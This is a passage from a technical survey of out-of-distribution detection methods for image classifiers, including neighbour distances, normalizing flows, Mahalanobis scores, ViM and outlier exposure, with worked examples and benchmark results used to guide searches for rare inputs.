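A yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple way to set one, which is to compute the k-th distance for each of the n reference inputs, sort these distances in ascending order, and take the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of ordinary inputs one is willing to flag. With 10,000 reference inputs and α = 5%, that is the 9,500th distance. A search that labels inputs from the top of a ranking until the money runs out doesn't need a threshold.

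In the example, the nearest neighbours of 5 are the values 1 and 9, both at a distance of 4, so r₁ and r₂ are both 4. For the training value 0.5, not counting itself, r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5. At k = 3 the order reverses. The third neighbour of 5 is 4.5 away, but class A contains only two values besides 0.5, so the third neighbour of 0.5 is the value 9, at a distance of 8.5. In general, a group with k members or fewer looks sparse however tightly it is packed. This may be useful when the aim is to find kinds of input with few training examples. A small k has the opposite weakness, since one stray training example can make a nearly empty region look occupied.

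For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k = 1,000 from a list of candidates. Each class has about 1,000 training images, so the distance to the 1,000th neighbour reaches roughly the edge of an ordinary image's class. Averaging the distances to the first k neighbours worked about as well.

The method has to store the features of every training image, which takes about 10 gigabytes for 1.28 million images with 2,048 features each. But Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training set worked nearly as well, provided that k was also reduced, from 1,000 to 10. With features from a contrastively trained ResNet-50 (one trained to place images of the same class close together), the share of foreign images wrongly accepted as ordinary rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. The method was also faster than the Mahalanobis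 distance. With an ordinary ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 10.3 milliseconds using the full training set and 7.0 using the 1% sample, compared with 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Local outlier factor

The *local outlier factor*, which dates from 2000, compares a point's density with that of its neighbours. It begins with a smoothed distance from v to a neighbour u, which is never smaller than u's own distance to its k-th neighbour:

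reach(v, u) = max(r_k(u), ‖v − u‖)

The local density of v is one divided by the average of reach(v, u) over v's k nearest neighbours. The factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of v. A value near 1 means v lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours do, and a much larger value means v is more isolated than they are.

With k = 2, the neighbours of 5 are 1 and 9, and each smoothed distance is 4, so the local density at 5 is 0.25. The local density at both 1 and 9 is 1.33. The factor for 5 is therefore 1.33 / 0.25, or 5.3, compared with 1.3 for the training value 0.5.

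If we add a class C with the values 50, 60 and 70, its middle member has the same local outlier factor as 0.5, because stretching a group twentyfold doesn't change the ratios. But its distance to the second neighbour is 10, so r₂ would rank this ordinary member of class C as more of an outlier than the new input at 5. The local outlier factor avoids that mistake, but it would miss a whole class that is thinly covered, because every member is as isolated as its neighbours. Someone looking for gaps in the training data may want to find such a class. The local outlier factor also takes more computation than the plain distance, because it needs the neighbours of every training point as well as those of the query.

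### Isolation forest

An *isolation forest* estimates no density and measures no distance. It counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest:

1. Draw a random sample of the training vectors, often a few hundred.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random cut between its smallest and largest value in the sample.
3. Repeat on each side of the cut until every point is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
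4. Build many such trees, and send each new input down all of them.

If h(v) is the number of cuts an input passes, the score is

s(v) = 2^(−E[h(v)] / c(n))

where E is the average over trees and n is now the sample size. The constant c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n is the average number of cuts in a random tree, and it makes scores from different sample sizes comparable. Isolated points need few cuts, so they score closer to 1.

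The method takes little compute, because the trees are small and scoring needs only a few comparisons per tree. But it does badly on the example. Trees built on all six training values give the new input an average of 2.61 cuts, exactly as many as the training values 1 and 9, and more than the 2.49 for 0 and 10. These averages give scores of 0.54 and 0.55 respectively, so the ends of the training data look slightly more unusual than the gap between the classes. This happens because the trees only make cuts that separate training points. After a cut between 1 and 9, the new input is grouped with one of the classes and ends up with the member closest to it, which is 1 or 9.

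Adding the new input to the data before growing the trees solves the problem here, because a cut can then fall between it and its neighbours. Isolating the new input then takes 2.42 cuts on average, the fewest of any point, compared with 2.85 for the points at the ends. Pool-based selection allows this because the pool is available in advance. But if the pool contains many similar unusual inputs, they will make one another harder to isolate.

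Sun and colleagues compared their method, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with isolation forests and the local outlier factor. All three used the same features, from a contrastively trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the isolation forest accepted 65% of out-of-distribution images, the local outlier factor 40% and the k-th neighbour distance 11%. Sun and colleagues were testing their own method, and on only one small dataset, but the gap is large.

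### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network f that transforms feature vectors into points that follow a standard Gaussian. It is invertible, so no two vectors land on the same point. One can then calculate the density of a feature vector exactly with the change-of-variables formula:

p(v) = q(f(v)) · |det ∂f/∂v|

Here q is the density of the standard Gaussian, and the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around v. For example, if a single feature is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then f(v) = 2v turns it into a standard Gaussian, whose density at 0 is 0.399. The stretch factor is 2, so p(0) = 2 × 0.399 = 0.798, which is the peak density of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5.

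For long vectors, the determinant would be expensive unless f has a special form. Many flows therefore use *coupling layers*. Each layer copies one part of the vector, v₁, and uses it to calculate a shift t and a scale s for the other part, v₂:

y₁ = v₁ and y₂ = (v₂ + t(v₁)) · exp(s(v₁))

Subtraction and division undo the step, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the scales. Successive layers change different parts of the vector. Training adjusts the layers to make the training vectors as probable as possible.

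The example shows that both factors in the formula matter. A flow that reproduced the kernel estimate with bandwidth 1 would map the new input at 5 to the centre of the Gaussian, because half of the training data lie on each side of it. The input's density would be low only because f compresses the gap between the classes, with a stretch factor of about 0.0001 at 5 compared with 0.58 at 0.5. A flow has to compress an empty gap to represent it, which takes a steep change in f at both edges. If the network learns too gentle a change, some density remains in the gap.

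Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fit a normalizing flow to the last-layer features of trained classifiers, without using the class labels. Stopping very early worked better. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features, the AUROC for photographs of house numbers was 96.1% after the first pass over the training data and 84.4% by epoch 999. Longer training made both the house numbers and the ordinary images more probable under the flow, and widened the gap between training images and unseen ordinary images. The best stopping point depended on the foreign dataset and came long before the loss on held-out data began to rise, which is the usual warning sign. They therefore stop after one pass in all their experiments, which makes the fit quick but leaves no principled way to tell when it is good enough.

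Normalizing flows fitted to features also perform unevenly across datasets. With features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a flow detected close-up textures with an AUROC of 98.2% but photographs of places with an AUROC of 72.5%. Waymo also uses a flow to rank objects by rarity.

### What the data leave open

Every wrong answer about the value 5 comes from assuming something untrue of the six training values, such as that they form a single cluster or that their groups have more than k members. Held-out data can reveal some of these false assumptions. The single Gaussian has a typical density of 0.054 even at the values it was fitted to, less than half the typical density that the kernel estimate with bandwidth 1 gives to values left out of its fit.

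But no score on ordinary data can determine a model's density elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove this by construction in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They start with any bounded density model and draw balls around the training points, small enough that together they hold less than half of the total probability. They leave the density inside these balls unchanged and move the remaining probability into tiny balls around any chosen out-of-distribution inputs. The new model gives the training data the same likelihood as before, but can give the out-of-distribution inputs an arbitrarily high density.

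The density a model assigns to regions without data depends on its form and how it is trained. It therefore seems wise to rank a pool with two estimators that make different assumptions, such as class-conditional Gaussians and nearest-neighbour distances, and to look at some of the inputs on which they disagree before paying for thousands of labels.

### Why not use pixels

The best-known failure of density models came from flows and similar models trained directly on pixels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable.

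| Training data | Ordinary test images | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The flow therefore gives a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical image of the kind it was trained on. A search for low density would have picked the animals before the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single colour had even higher density, at only 0.59 bits per value.

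Part of the explanation is that the house-number images vary less around a similar average. For a Gaussian with variance σ², the average log density of a dataset with the same mean and variance s² is

−½ log(2πσ²) − s² / (2σ²)

This increases as s² shrinks, regardless of what the images show. Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximate version for flows with a constant stretch factor, and find that the house-number images (SVHN) have lower variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making the images greyer made them more probable, as expected from the formula.

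Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failure to how flows predict pixels. In a common design, each coupling layer copies alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern and uses them to shift and scale the others. The density is high if the layer predicts those other pixels well. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture, so a flow trained on clothing can fill in a handwritten digit almost perfectly. Blocking this shortcut, with other patterns or a narrow bottleneck inside the layers, improved the ranking but didn't fully solve the problem.

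They then trained flows on features, using 1,792 numbers per image from an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on celebrity faces or house numbers now separated their own images from those of other datasets almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a lower average density than CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC was only 73%. Using features therefore corrects the reversal in average density but doesn't guarantee a good ranking, and no estimator can detect a difference between images that the features have lost.

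### The typical set

Even a correct density can mislead in high dimensions. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian over images whose mean is uniform grey. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look like it.

This is because, in a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the volume at distance r from the mean grows as r^(d−1), while the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2). The probability that a sample lies at distance r is proportional to their product, r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at √(d−1). With 2,048 dimensions, nearly all samples lie between 43 and 48 from the mean. The density at the mean is roughly 10⁴⁴⁵ times higher than at a typical sample, but the region around the mean is so small that samples almost never fall there.

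The *typical set* is the region where samples actually fall. Formally, it contains the points whose negative log density is close to its average H over the distribution:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell. Nalisnick and colleagues turn the definition into a test that estimates H from the training data and flags a batch of inputs if its average negative log density is too far from H in *either* direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) likewise explains that flows often give ordinary inputs a low likelihood because those inputs lie in the shell of the flow's Gaussian, far from its peak.

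With class Gaussians, ranking inputs by D² misses outliers that are unusually close to the class mean. If the model fits, D² for ordinary inputs with 2,048 features averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. A value of 500 is then as strange as 3,596, but the ranking puts it at the bottom. Ranking by distance to neighbours has the same problem. Two samples from a 2,048-dimensional standard Gaussian are about 64 apart, but the mean is only about 45 from each, so a point at the mean looks like less of an outlier than the samples do.

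It is less clear that typicality explains the house numbers. The features in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, yet the gross reversal still disappeared, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. They also point out that the test fails when foreign inputs happen to have the same likelihoods as ordinary ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define usefully beyond simple distributions. An easy precaution in a search is to look at the inputs with unusually *high* density as well. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, that density values depend on the choice of coordinates.

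### Which layer, and how many numbers

Most methods use the feature vector from the second-to-last layer, but earlier layers can help. Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score at several layers of a ResNet and combined the scores in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation samples. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the score from the second-to-last layer alone detected 54.5% of house-number images, and the combined score detected 91.5%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and house numbers differ greatly from photographs of animals in both. It's an open question whether early layers would help as much with an ordinary photograph of a familiar object in an odd pose.

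Earlier layers also output far more numbers, because they compute each feature at every position in a grid over the image. Lee and colleagues average each feature over the grid, which makes the covariance matrix manageable but discards information about where in the image the feature appeared.

Reducing the vector further can make detection worse. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. With the two features whose standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, an input that is average in the first but 2 units off in the second is 20 standard deviations from the mean, yet it looks perfectly average if one keeps only the direction with the most variance. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with a learned reduction. The contrastively trained network has a small extra output of 128 numbers, and neighbour distances in that output detected foreign images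 less well than distances between the full 2,048 features on all four test sets.

### The length of the feature vector

A further choice is whether to scale each vector to length one before measuring anything:

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Scaling feature vectors to unit length removes differences in length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are 5 apart, both become (0.6, 0.8). Cook and colleagues explain that, leaving out the constants, a classifier's logits are the length ‖v‖ times a weighted sum of the scaled vector v̂, so the direction determines which class has the highest logit and the length determines the softmax confidence. A perfect picture of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, and a density model would then rate it as rare merely because the network's confidence is very high. Removing the length is therefore attractive for a search that aims to separate rarity from uncertainty. Cook and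 colleagues also found that images with a higher density were more likely to be classified correctly, but only when the features were scaled.

Scaling the vectors is close to essential for neighbour distances. In the ImageNet experiment by Sun and colleagues, it lowered the share of foreign images that passed as ordinary by 61 percentage points. Before scaling, ordinary images had longer vectors than foreign ones in their network, so the ordinary images were further apart.

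Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed that scaling also fixes many of the problems with class Gaussians. If the features in a class were Gaussian, they would lie in a thin shell and their lengths would hardly vary. But in several networks, the lengths vary widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors then get a small Mahalanobis distance whatever they show. Plain black or single-coloured images tend to have short vectors, which explains why the ordinary Mahalanobis score often failed on simple synthetic images. A score failed on a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. Across three networks, the ordinary score failed on between 5 and 14 of the 17 sets, depending on the network. After scaling, it failed on none.

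Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, scaling lowered the average share of foreign images that passed from 42.5% to 34.9%. It did not help three of them, including two vision transformers whose training recipe already gives well-behaved lengths, which left little to correct. Müller and Hein also find that foreign images do not have shorter vectors in every network, contrary to what earlier work suggested, so vector length is not a dependable outlier score.

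### Per class or global

The value 5 shows the danger of one Gaussian for all the data, but a global fit has a use as a correction. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance under a global Gaussian from the squared distance to the nearest class:

D²_rel(v) = min_c D²_c(v) − D²_global(v)

For the new input, the two terms are 121.5 and 0, so it still stands out. The subtraction is meant to reduce the effect of features that vary in the same way for all classes. An unusual value in such a feature raises both distances, so most of its effect cancels, leaving a measure of how unusual the input is for its class.

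In the tests by Müller and Hein, the correction barely improved the ordinary distance, lowering the share of images from unknown classes that passed from 42.5% to 41.8%. When the vectors were scaled to length one, the correction raised that share from 34.9% to 38.9%. It might do more harm with known objects in unfamiliar conditions, because it can cancel the effect of darkness, fog or anything else that affects every class alike, and a search for rare inputs may be meant to find such conditions.

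## What out-of-distribution detectors measure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score S(x) for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. In this section, a higher score means that the input looks less like the training data, although many papers use the opposite sign. Engineers usually set τ so that 95% of ordinary validation images pass. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists several responses to a flagged input: asking a person for help, moving to a safe state, or making no prediction.

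*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping", an example of an error a detector should catch. Researchers have built dozens of detectors for such cases, but they measure different things. Some of the best known measure only the classifier's confidence in its label, so searching a pool with one of them is not a search for rare inputs.

### New classes and new appearances

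Papers define out-of-distribution detection in two ways. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as determining whether an input differs from the training distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an image is out-of-distribution only if it shows no object from any of the model's training classes, even in the background.

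ImageNet-A's photographs look different from ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they are out-of-distribution under the broad definition. But they all show objects from known classes, so they count as in-distribution under the narrow definition. A perfect detector of unknown classes would pass all 7,500 to the classifier, which would misclassify most of them.

Test sets follow the same division. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of 31,807 images from 637 unknown classes, as a test of semantic shift, and ImageNet-A as a test of covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts OOD detection in one framework with the related fields of anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection. Open-set recognition also requires the model to classify known objects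 accurately.

A detector can be good at one kind of shift and nearly useless for the other. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to an image in steps, and the network predicts the noise at each step. The detector then computes two sums, one of the squared predictions and one of their squared changes between steps. It compares these sums with those of about 100 ordinary images and uses no class labels.

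With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the diffusion detector's AUROC was 95.1% for house numbers and 96.5% for celebrity faces, but only 54.7% for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in the same style but of other classes. Its average of 93.7% over twelve pairs of datasets hides this weakness. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports 90.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 for a detector based on a trained classifier. The diffusion detector evidently responds to how pictures look, whereas the classifier's features also carry information about what the pictures show.

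The likelihood baseline in the same comparison had an AUROC of 4.6% for house numbers. This is the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found in flows trained on pixels. Reversing the ranking would have given 95.4%, but nobody could have known in advance to do so. With house numbers as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the same baseline got 95.4% without any reversal.

### Scores from the classifier's output

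The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top label. An image counts as foreign if this is low. Two other detectors use the logits z before softmax. One takes the largest logit, and the other computes the *energy*:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Energy is low when at least one logit is high, so it behaves much like the negative of the largest logit. For example, an image with the logits 5, 3 and 1 has lower energy than one with the logits 2, 0 and −2.

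| Quantity | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 2, 0, −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 87% | 87% |
| Largest logit | 5 | 2 |
| Energy | −5.14 | −2.14 |

Suppose two images have logits that differ only by a constant, with the second image's logits lower. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives both images the same score, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The largest logit and the energy both rate the second image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. This can help, since unfamiliar objects often produce weak evidence for every class. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't make the overall level of the logits reflect how common an input is.

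All three scores therefore depend on how strongly the model matches the image to some label. MSP measures label uncertainty and gives no further information about rarity, so it flags the figure half hidden behind a van and misses a costumed pedestrian whom the model confidently classifies as a traffic cone. The largest logit and the energy may treat either case a little differently, but they also miss confident mistakes.

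### Scores from the features

Computing logits from features loses information. A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which an image's features can change without changing any logit. No score based on the output can reflect such a change. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that, by changing an image's features only in these directions, one can alter the image until it resembles nothing in the training data while the classifier stays confident.

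Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance or on nearest neighbours use all the features, and so does the *residual* score. The directions in which the training features are largest on average span the principal space, and the residual score measures the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside this space. This is the part that principal component analysis discards, and it revealed the outlier in the earlier example with two features.

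The bounding-box detector of Yahiaoui and colleagues is cruder and easier to inspect. It divides each class's training images into clusters and stores the smallest and largest value of every monitored number in each cluster. A new image's score is the number of its values that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. Engineers can see which values were unusual, and the detector needs to store only the ranges. But a value just outside its range counts as much as one far outside.

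Feature scores also lose information. The residual doesn't use the classes, so it doesn't indicate which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues think this is why it did worse on photographs of unfamiliar plant species, where small differences between similar classes matter.

### Combining both

Wang and colleagues' own detector, ViM, adds an imaginary "none of these" class to the classifier:

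1. Compute the image's logits and the length of its residual, r.
2. Multiply r by a constant α, which makes the average scaled residual on the training images equal to their average largest logit.
3. Treat αr as the logit of the extra class and apply softmax to all the logits.
4. Use the extra class's probability as the score.

In a formula,

ViM(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

If α is 3 and the logits are again 5, 3 and 1, a residual of 1 gives an extra logit of 3, with a probability of 10.5%. A residual of 3 gives an extra logit of 9, with a probability of 97.9%, although the three original logits haven't changed. Ranking by ViM is the same as ranking by αr + E(x), so the detector is the energy score with a correction for features that the logits don't reflect. On BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four test sets, compared with 86.6% for the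 best of the older detectors.

Some newer methods blur the division between features and logits. SCALE rescales the features, passes them through the classifier's last layer, and computes the energy. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changes an earlier step. A convolutional network usually averages each feature over all positions in the image, and DAVIS adds information about the largest value or the spread before applying another detector. Both methods change the features, but when the final score is an energy score, it still depends on the logits.

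Some OOD detectors are therefore not feature-based, so anyone who reads that a search used an OOD detector needs to check what it computed. If it computed maximum softmax probability (MSP), the search ranked inputs by label uncertainty.

### Three uses in a search

Someone looking for natural adversarial examples can use a detector to rank the pool, to remove pictures of things the model has no label for, or as the system whose mistakes they want to find. These uses call for different ends of the ranking:

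| Use of the detector | What to look for | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking a pool for labellers | Rare inputs from known classes | High |
| Removing unknown classes | Inputs to keep | Low |
| Testing the detector | Unknown objects that it misses | Low |
| Testing the detector | Known objects that it flags | High |

Using an outlier score to choose inputs for labelling conflicts with using it to remove foreign inputs, because both uses select the highest-scoring inputs. Suppose a pool of street pictures contains 500 costumed pedestrians and 2,000 objects that fit none of the labels, such as mattresses on the road, and a neighbour-distance score puts all 2,500 at the top in random order. Labelling the top 1,000 would then find about 200 costumed pedestrians and 800 of the other objects. Removing the highest-scoring inputs first would remove both kinds together.

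A second detector that uses different information might separate unusual members of known classes from objects of unknown classes. One could rank inputs by feature distance and discard only those on which the classifier is also unsure. This would keep a pedestrian that the classifier confidently calls a cone, but it would also keep a mattress given the same label with confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues faced this problem when they collected difficult pictures of unknown classes. They concluded that automatic filtering would need a detector that could already do the task, and they checked every image themselves. In a search for natural adversarial examples, the simplest solution may be to give the labellers a "none of these" button.

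### Results on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures for ImageNet-O that a classifier labeled with high confidence, which should hurt output-based detectors more than feature-based ones. Hassan and colleagues tested both kinds on ImageNet-O and on NINCO, a set of pictures from unknown classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues collected and cleaned by eye. The table gives the AUROC for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-B.

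| Detector | ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 | NINCO, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O, ConvNeXt-B | NINCO, ConvNeXt-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP (output) | 28.6% | 79.9% | 52.2% | 69.9% |
| Energy (output) | 41.8% | 79.7% | 60.8% | 82.7% |
| k-th neighbour (features) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 73.9% | 81.9% |

With ResNet-50, MSP does much worse than chance on ImageNet-O. When an ImageNet-O image is paired with an ordinary one, the network is more confident about the ImageNet-O image in about 71% of pairs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP and energy both accept every ImageNet-O image. This would be expected if the pretrained network tested were the one used to filter images for ImageNet-O, or a close relative of it. The k-th neighbour distance does far better, but still accepts 71% of the ImageNet-O images.

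On ConvNeXt-B, which has a different design, the neighbour distance leads energy on ImageNet-O by only 13 points, compared with 39 on ResNet-50. On NINCO the two are almost level. Much of the gap on ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from how ImageNet-O was built. The network used to filter ImageNet-A scores zero on it for the same kind of reason.

Confidence filtering doesn't fully explain why feature-based scores do better on ImageNet-O. Using BiT, Wang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis and residual scores detected ImageNet-O well, while every score based on logits or probabilities did worse. They saw a similar advantage on close-up photographs of textures, which nobody had filtered by confidence. On those photographs, a detector that measured only the angle between an image's feature vector and the directions that affect the logits had an AUROC of 95.5%.

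Texture images are unusually uniform, so a detector can do well on them by exploiting one peculiarity. For BiT, the best of nine detectors beat the average by 10.5 points on textures but by 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, a varied set of 17,632 photographs that Wang and colleagues selected image by image.

The ImageNet-O result means that a search using feature distance can find some confident mistakes that MSP is bound to miss. But these are mistakes about unknown objects, which may lie far from the training data simply because their classes aren't in it. That reason doesn't apply to a dragonfly photographed next to a yellow shovel, because dragonflies are a training class.

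### Known objects in "unknown" test sets

Test sets meant for unknown classes often contain images of known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
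| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from the class lists. Places has a "hayfield" category, but "hay" is an ImageNet class. The supposedly unknown classes behind ImageNet-O include "pickle", which overlaps with "cucumber". Other errors come from individual images, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped" or a plate next to a table knife.

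These errors penalise good detectors. In one picture, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, so the test counted this as a failure to detect an out-of-distribution image. A weaker model, ResNet-50, missed the pole and had low confidence, so it got credit for a detection.

This can distort the scores substantially. A perfect detector would rank every image without a known object above all ordinary images and treat the contaminated images as ordinary. Its AUROC on the contaminated part would be 50%, so on ImageNet-O it would get 79.8% + 20.2% / 2, or about 90%. It would get 79% on SSB-Hard and only 70% on Places. But Hassan and colleagues report 92.0% for SCALE on Places with ResNet-50. Assuming that they used the usual selection from Places, SCALE must have flagged many pictures of known objects, which raised its score.

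When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, both detectors they compared on a vision transformer improved, the Mahalanobis distance more than MSP. On Species, for example, the false positive rate fell by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for MSP. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated the advantage of feature scores on that network. More than 85% of one strong detector's supposed misses on Species contained a known object.

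Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. To avoid overlooking an object from an ImageNet class, they inspected each image alongside a vision transformer's five best guesses, and they left out doubtful cases. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class covers it, even though the scientific name for that class refers only to the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it doesn't belong to ImageNet's sea lion class.

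NINCO's makers chose its classes for difficulty and variety, so it isn't a random sample of everything a model might receive as input. They point out that nobody can sample randomly from all possible concepts. In tests of eleven detection methods on NINCO across many networks, most had trouble consistently beating MSP. Many methods, including some that did well on natural photographs, also failed on simple synthetic images.

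The contaminated pictures are worth checking for natural adversarial examples. A photograph labelled "sky" that contains a plane shows a known object in an unusual composition, but a filter based on the source label would discard it.

### Training on outliers

The detectors described so far use a classifier that is already trained. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead changed the training, in a method they called *outlier exposure*. They trained classifiers to spread their probability evenly over the labels when given an image from an auxiliary set of outliers. Users still don't know which out-of-distribution inputs will turn up later, so the method depends on the classifier learning something from the auxiliary set that generalizes.

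Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, argue that most randomly chosen outliers teach very little because they are too easy. If a network already recognises a page of text as foreign, another thousand pages hardly move the boundary between ordinary and foreign. The useful outliers lie near that boundary. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers, K + 1, whose probability is the OOD score, and each round of training goes as follows:

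1. Draw N images at random from the auxiliary set.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them from the lowest OOD score to the highest.
3. Skip the first qN images and take the next n.
4. Train for one round on the labelled data and these n outliers, with K + 1 as the outliers' label.

For CIFAR-10, N is 400,000, n is 100,000 and q is 0.125, so training skips the 50,000 outliers that look most like ordinary data and uses the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5, so training skips 200,000. Training on very easy outliers, with q at 0.75, made the detector worse.

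One possible reason to skip the hardest examples is contamination. CIFAR-10's images come from the auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images, so a photograph in that set with a very low OOD score could easily be an unlabelled dog, and training the network to classify it as an outlier would do damage.

The table gives the share of foreign images that passed as ordinary, averaged over six test sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
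| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 50.54% | 78.05% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 26.95% | 42.63% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 49.21% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 32.30% |

Training on outliers greatly improves detection on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure does worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no retraining, but ATOM does better than both. ATOM also alters some of the outliers during training to make the detector resist attacks, but Chen and colleagues found that mining outliers without this step worked about as well on unaltered out-of-distribution images.

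Mining here takes the lowest-ranked images from a pool to find those that lie outside the known classes but that the detector scores as ordinary. The filter behind ImageNet-O did much the same. This mining doesn't search for hard examples of known classes and could even make them harder to classify. A network that learns to reject anything that looks slightly wrong may also reject unusual dragonflies.

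### Whether detectors answer the right question

Critics argue that OOD detectors don't do their intended task and, separately, that the task itself is the wrong one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on supervised classifiers don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Uncertainty-based scores treat an unclear label as a sign that the input is foreign, and feature-based scores treat a large distance in feature space as that sign. The half-hidden figure has an unclear label but comes from the training distribution. Detectors can also miss foreign inputs, because a classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes. If those features make a mattress look like a parked van, its vector will lie among the vans, and no distance computed from the features can pick it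 out.

They argue that such errors are irreducible and that the usual improvements don't address the cause. These improvements include combining features with logits, using larger models and more data, estimating epistemic uncertainty, and outlier exposure. They also find fundamental limits in density models learned without labels, although these models address the right question more directly.

The argument seems right about guarantees but seems to understate how useful the detectors are. An imperfect proxy can still rank inputs well, and an AUROC near 90% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is well above the 50% expected by chance. In a search, though, the top of any such ranking will include inputs that aren't rare, and some rare inputs will never reach the top.

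The second complaint is that good OOD detection doesn't necessarily prevent errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions, and that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that the detector should reject exactly those inputs that the deployed model can't classify correctly, which makes the target depend on the model.

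The two targets agree on unknown classes, because any label the model gives them is wrong. They part ways on known ones:

| Input | Class-based target | Model-specific target |
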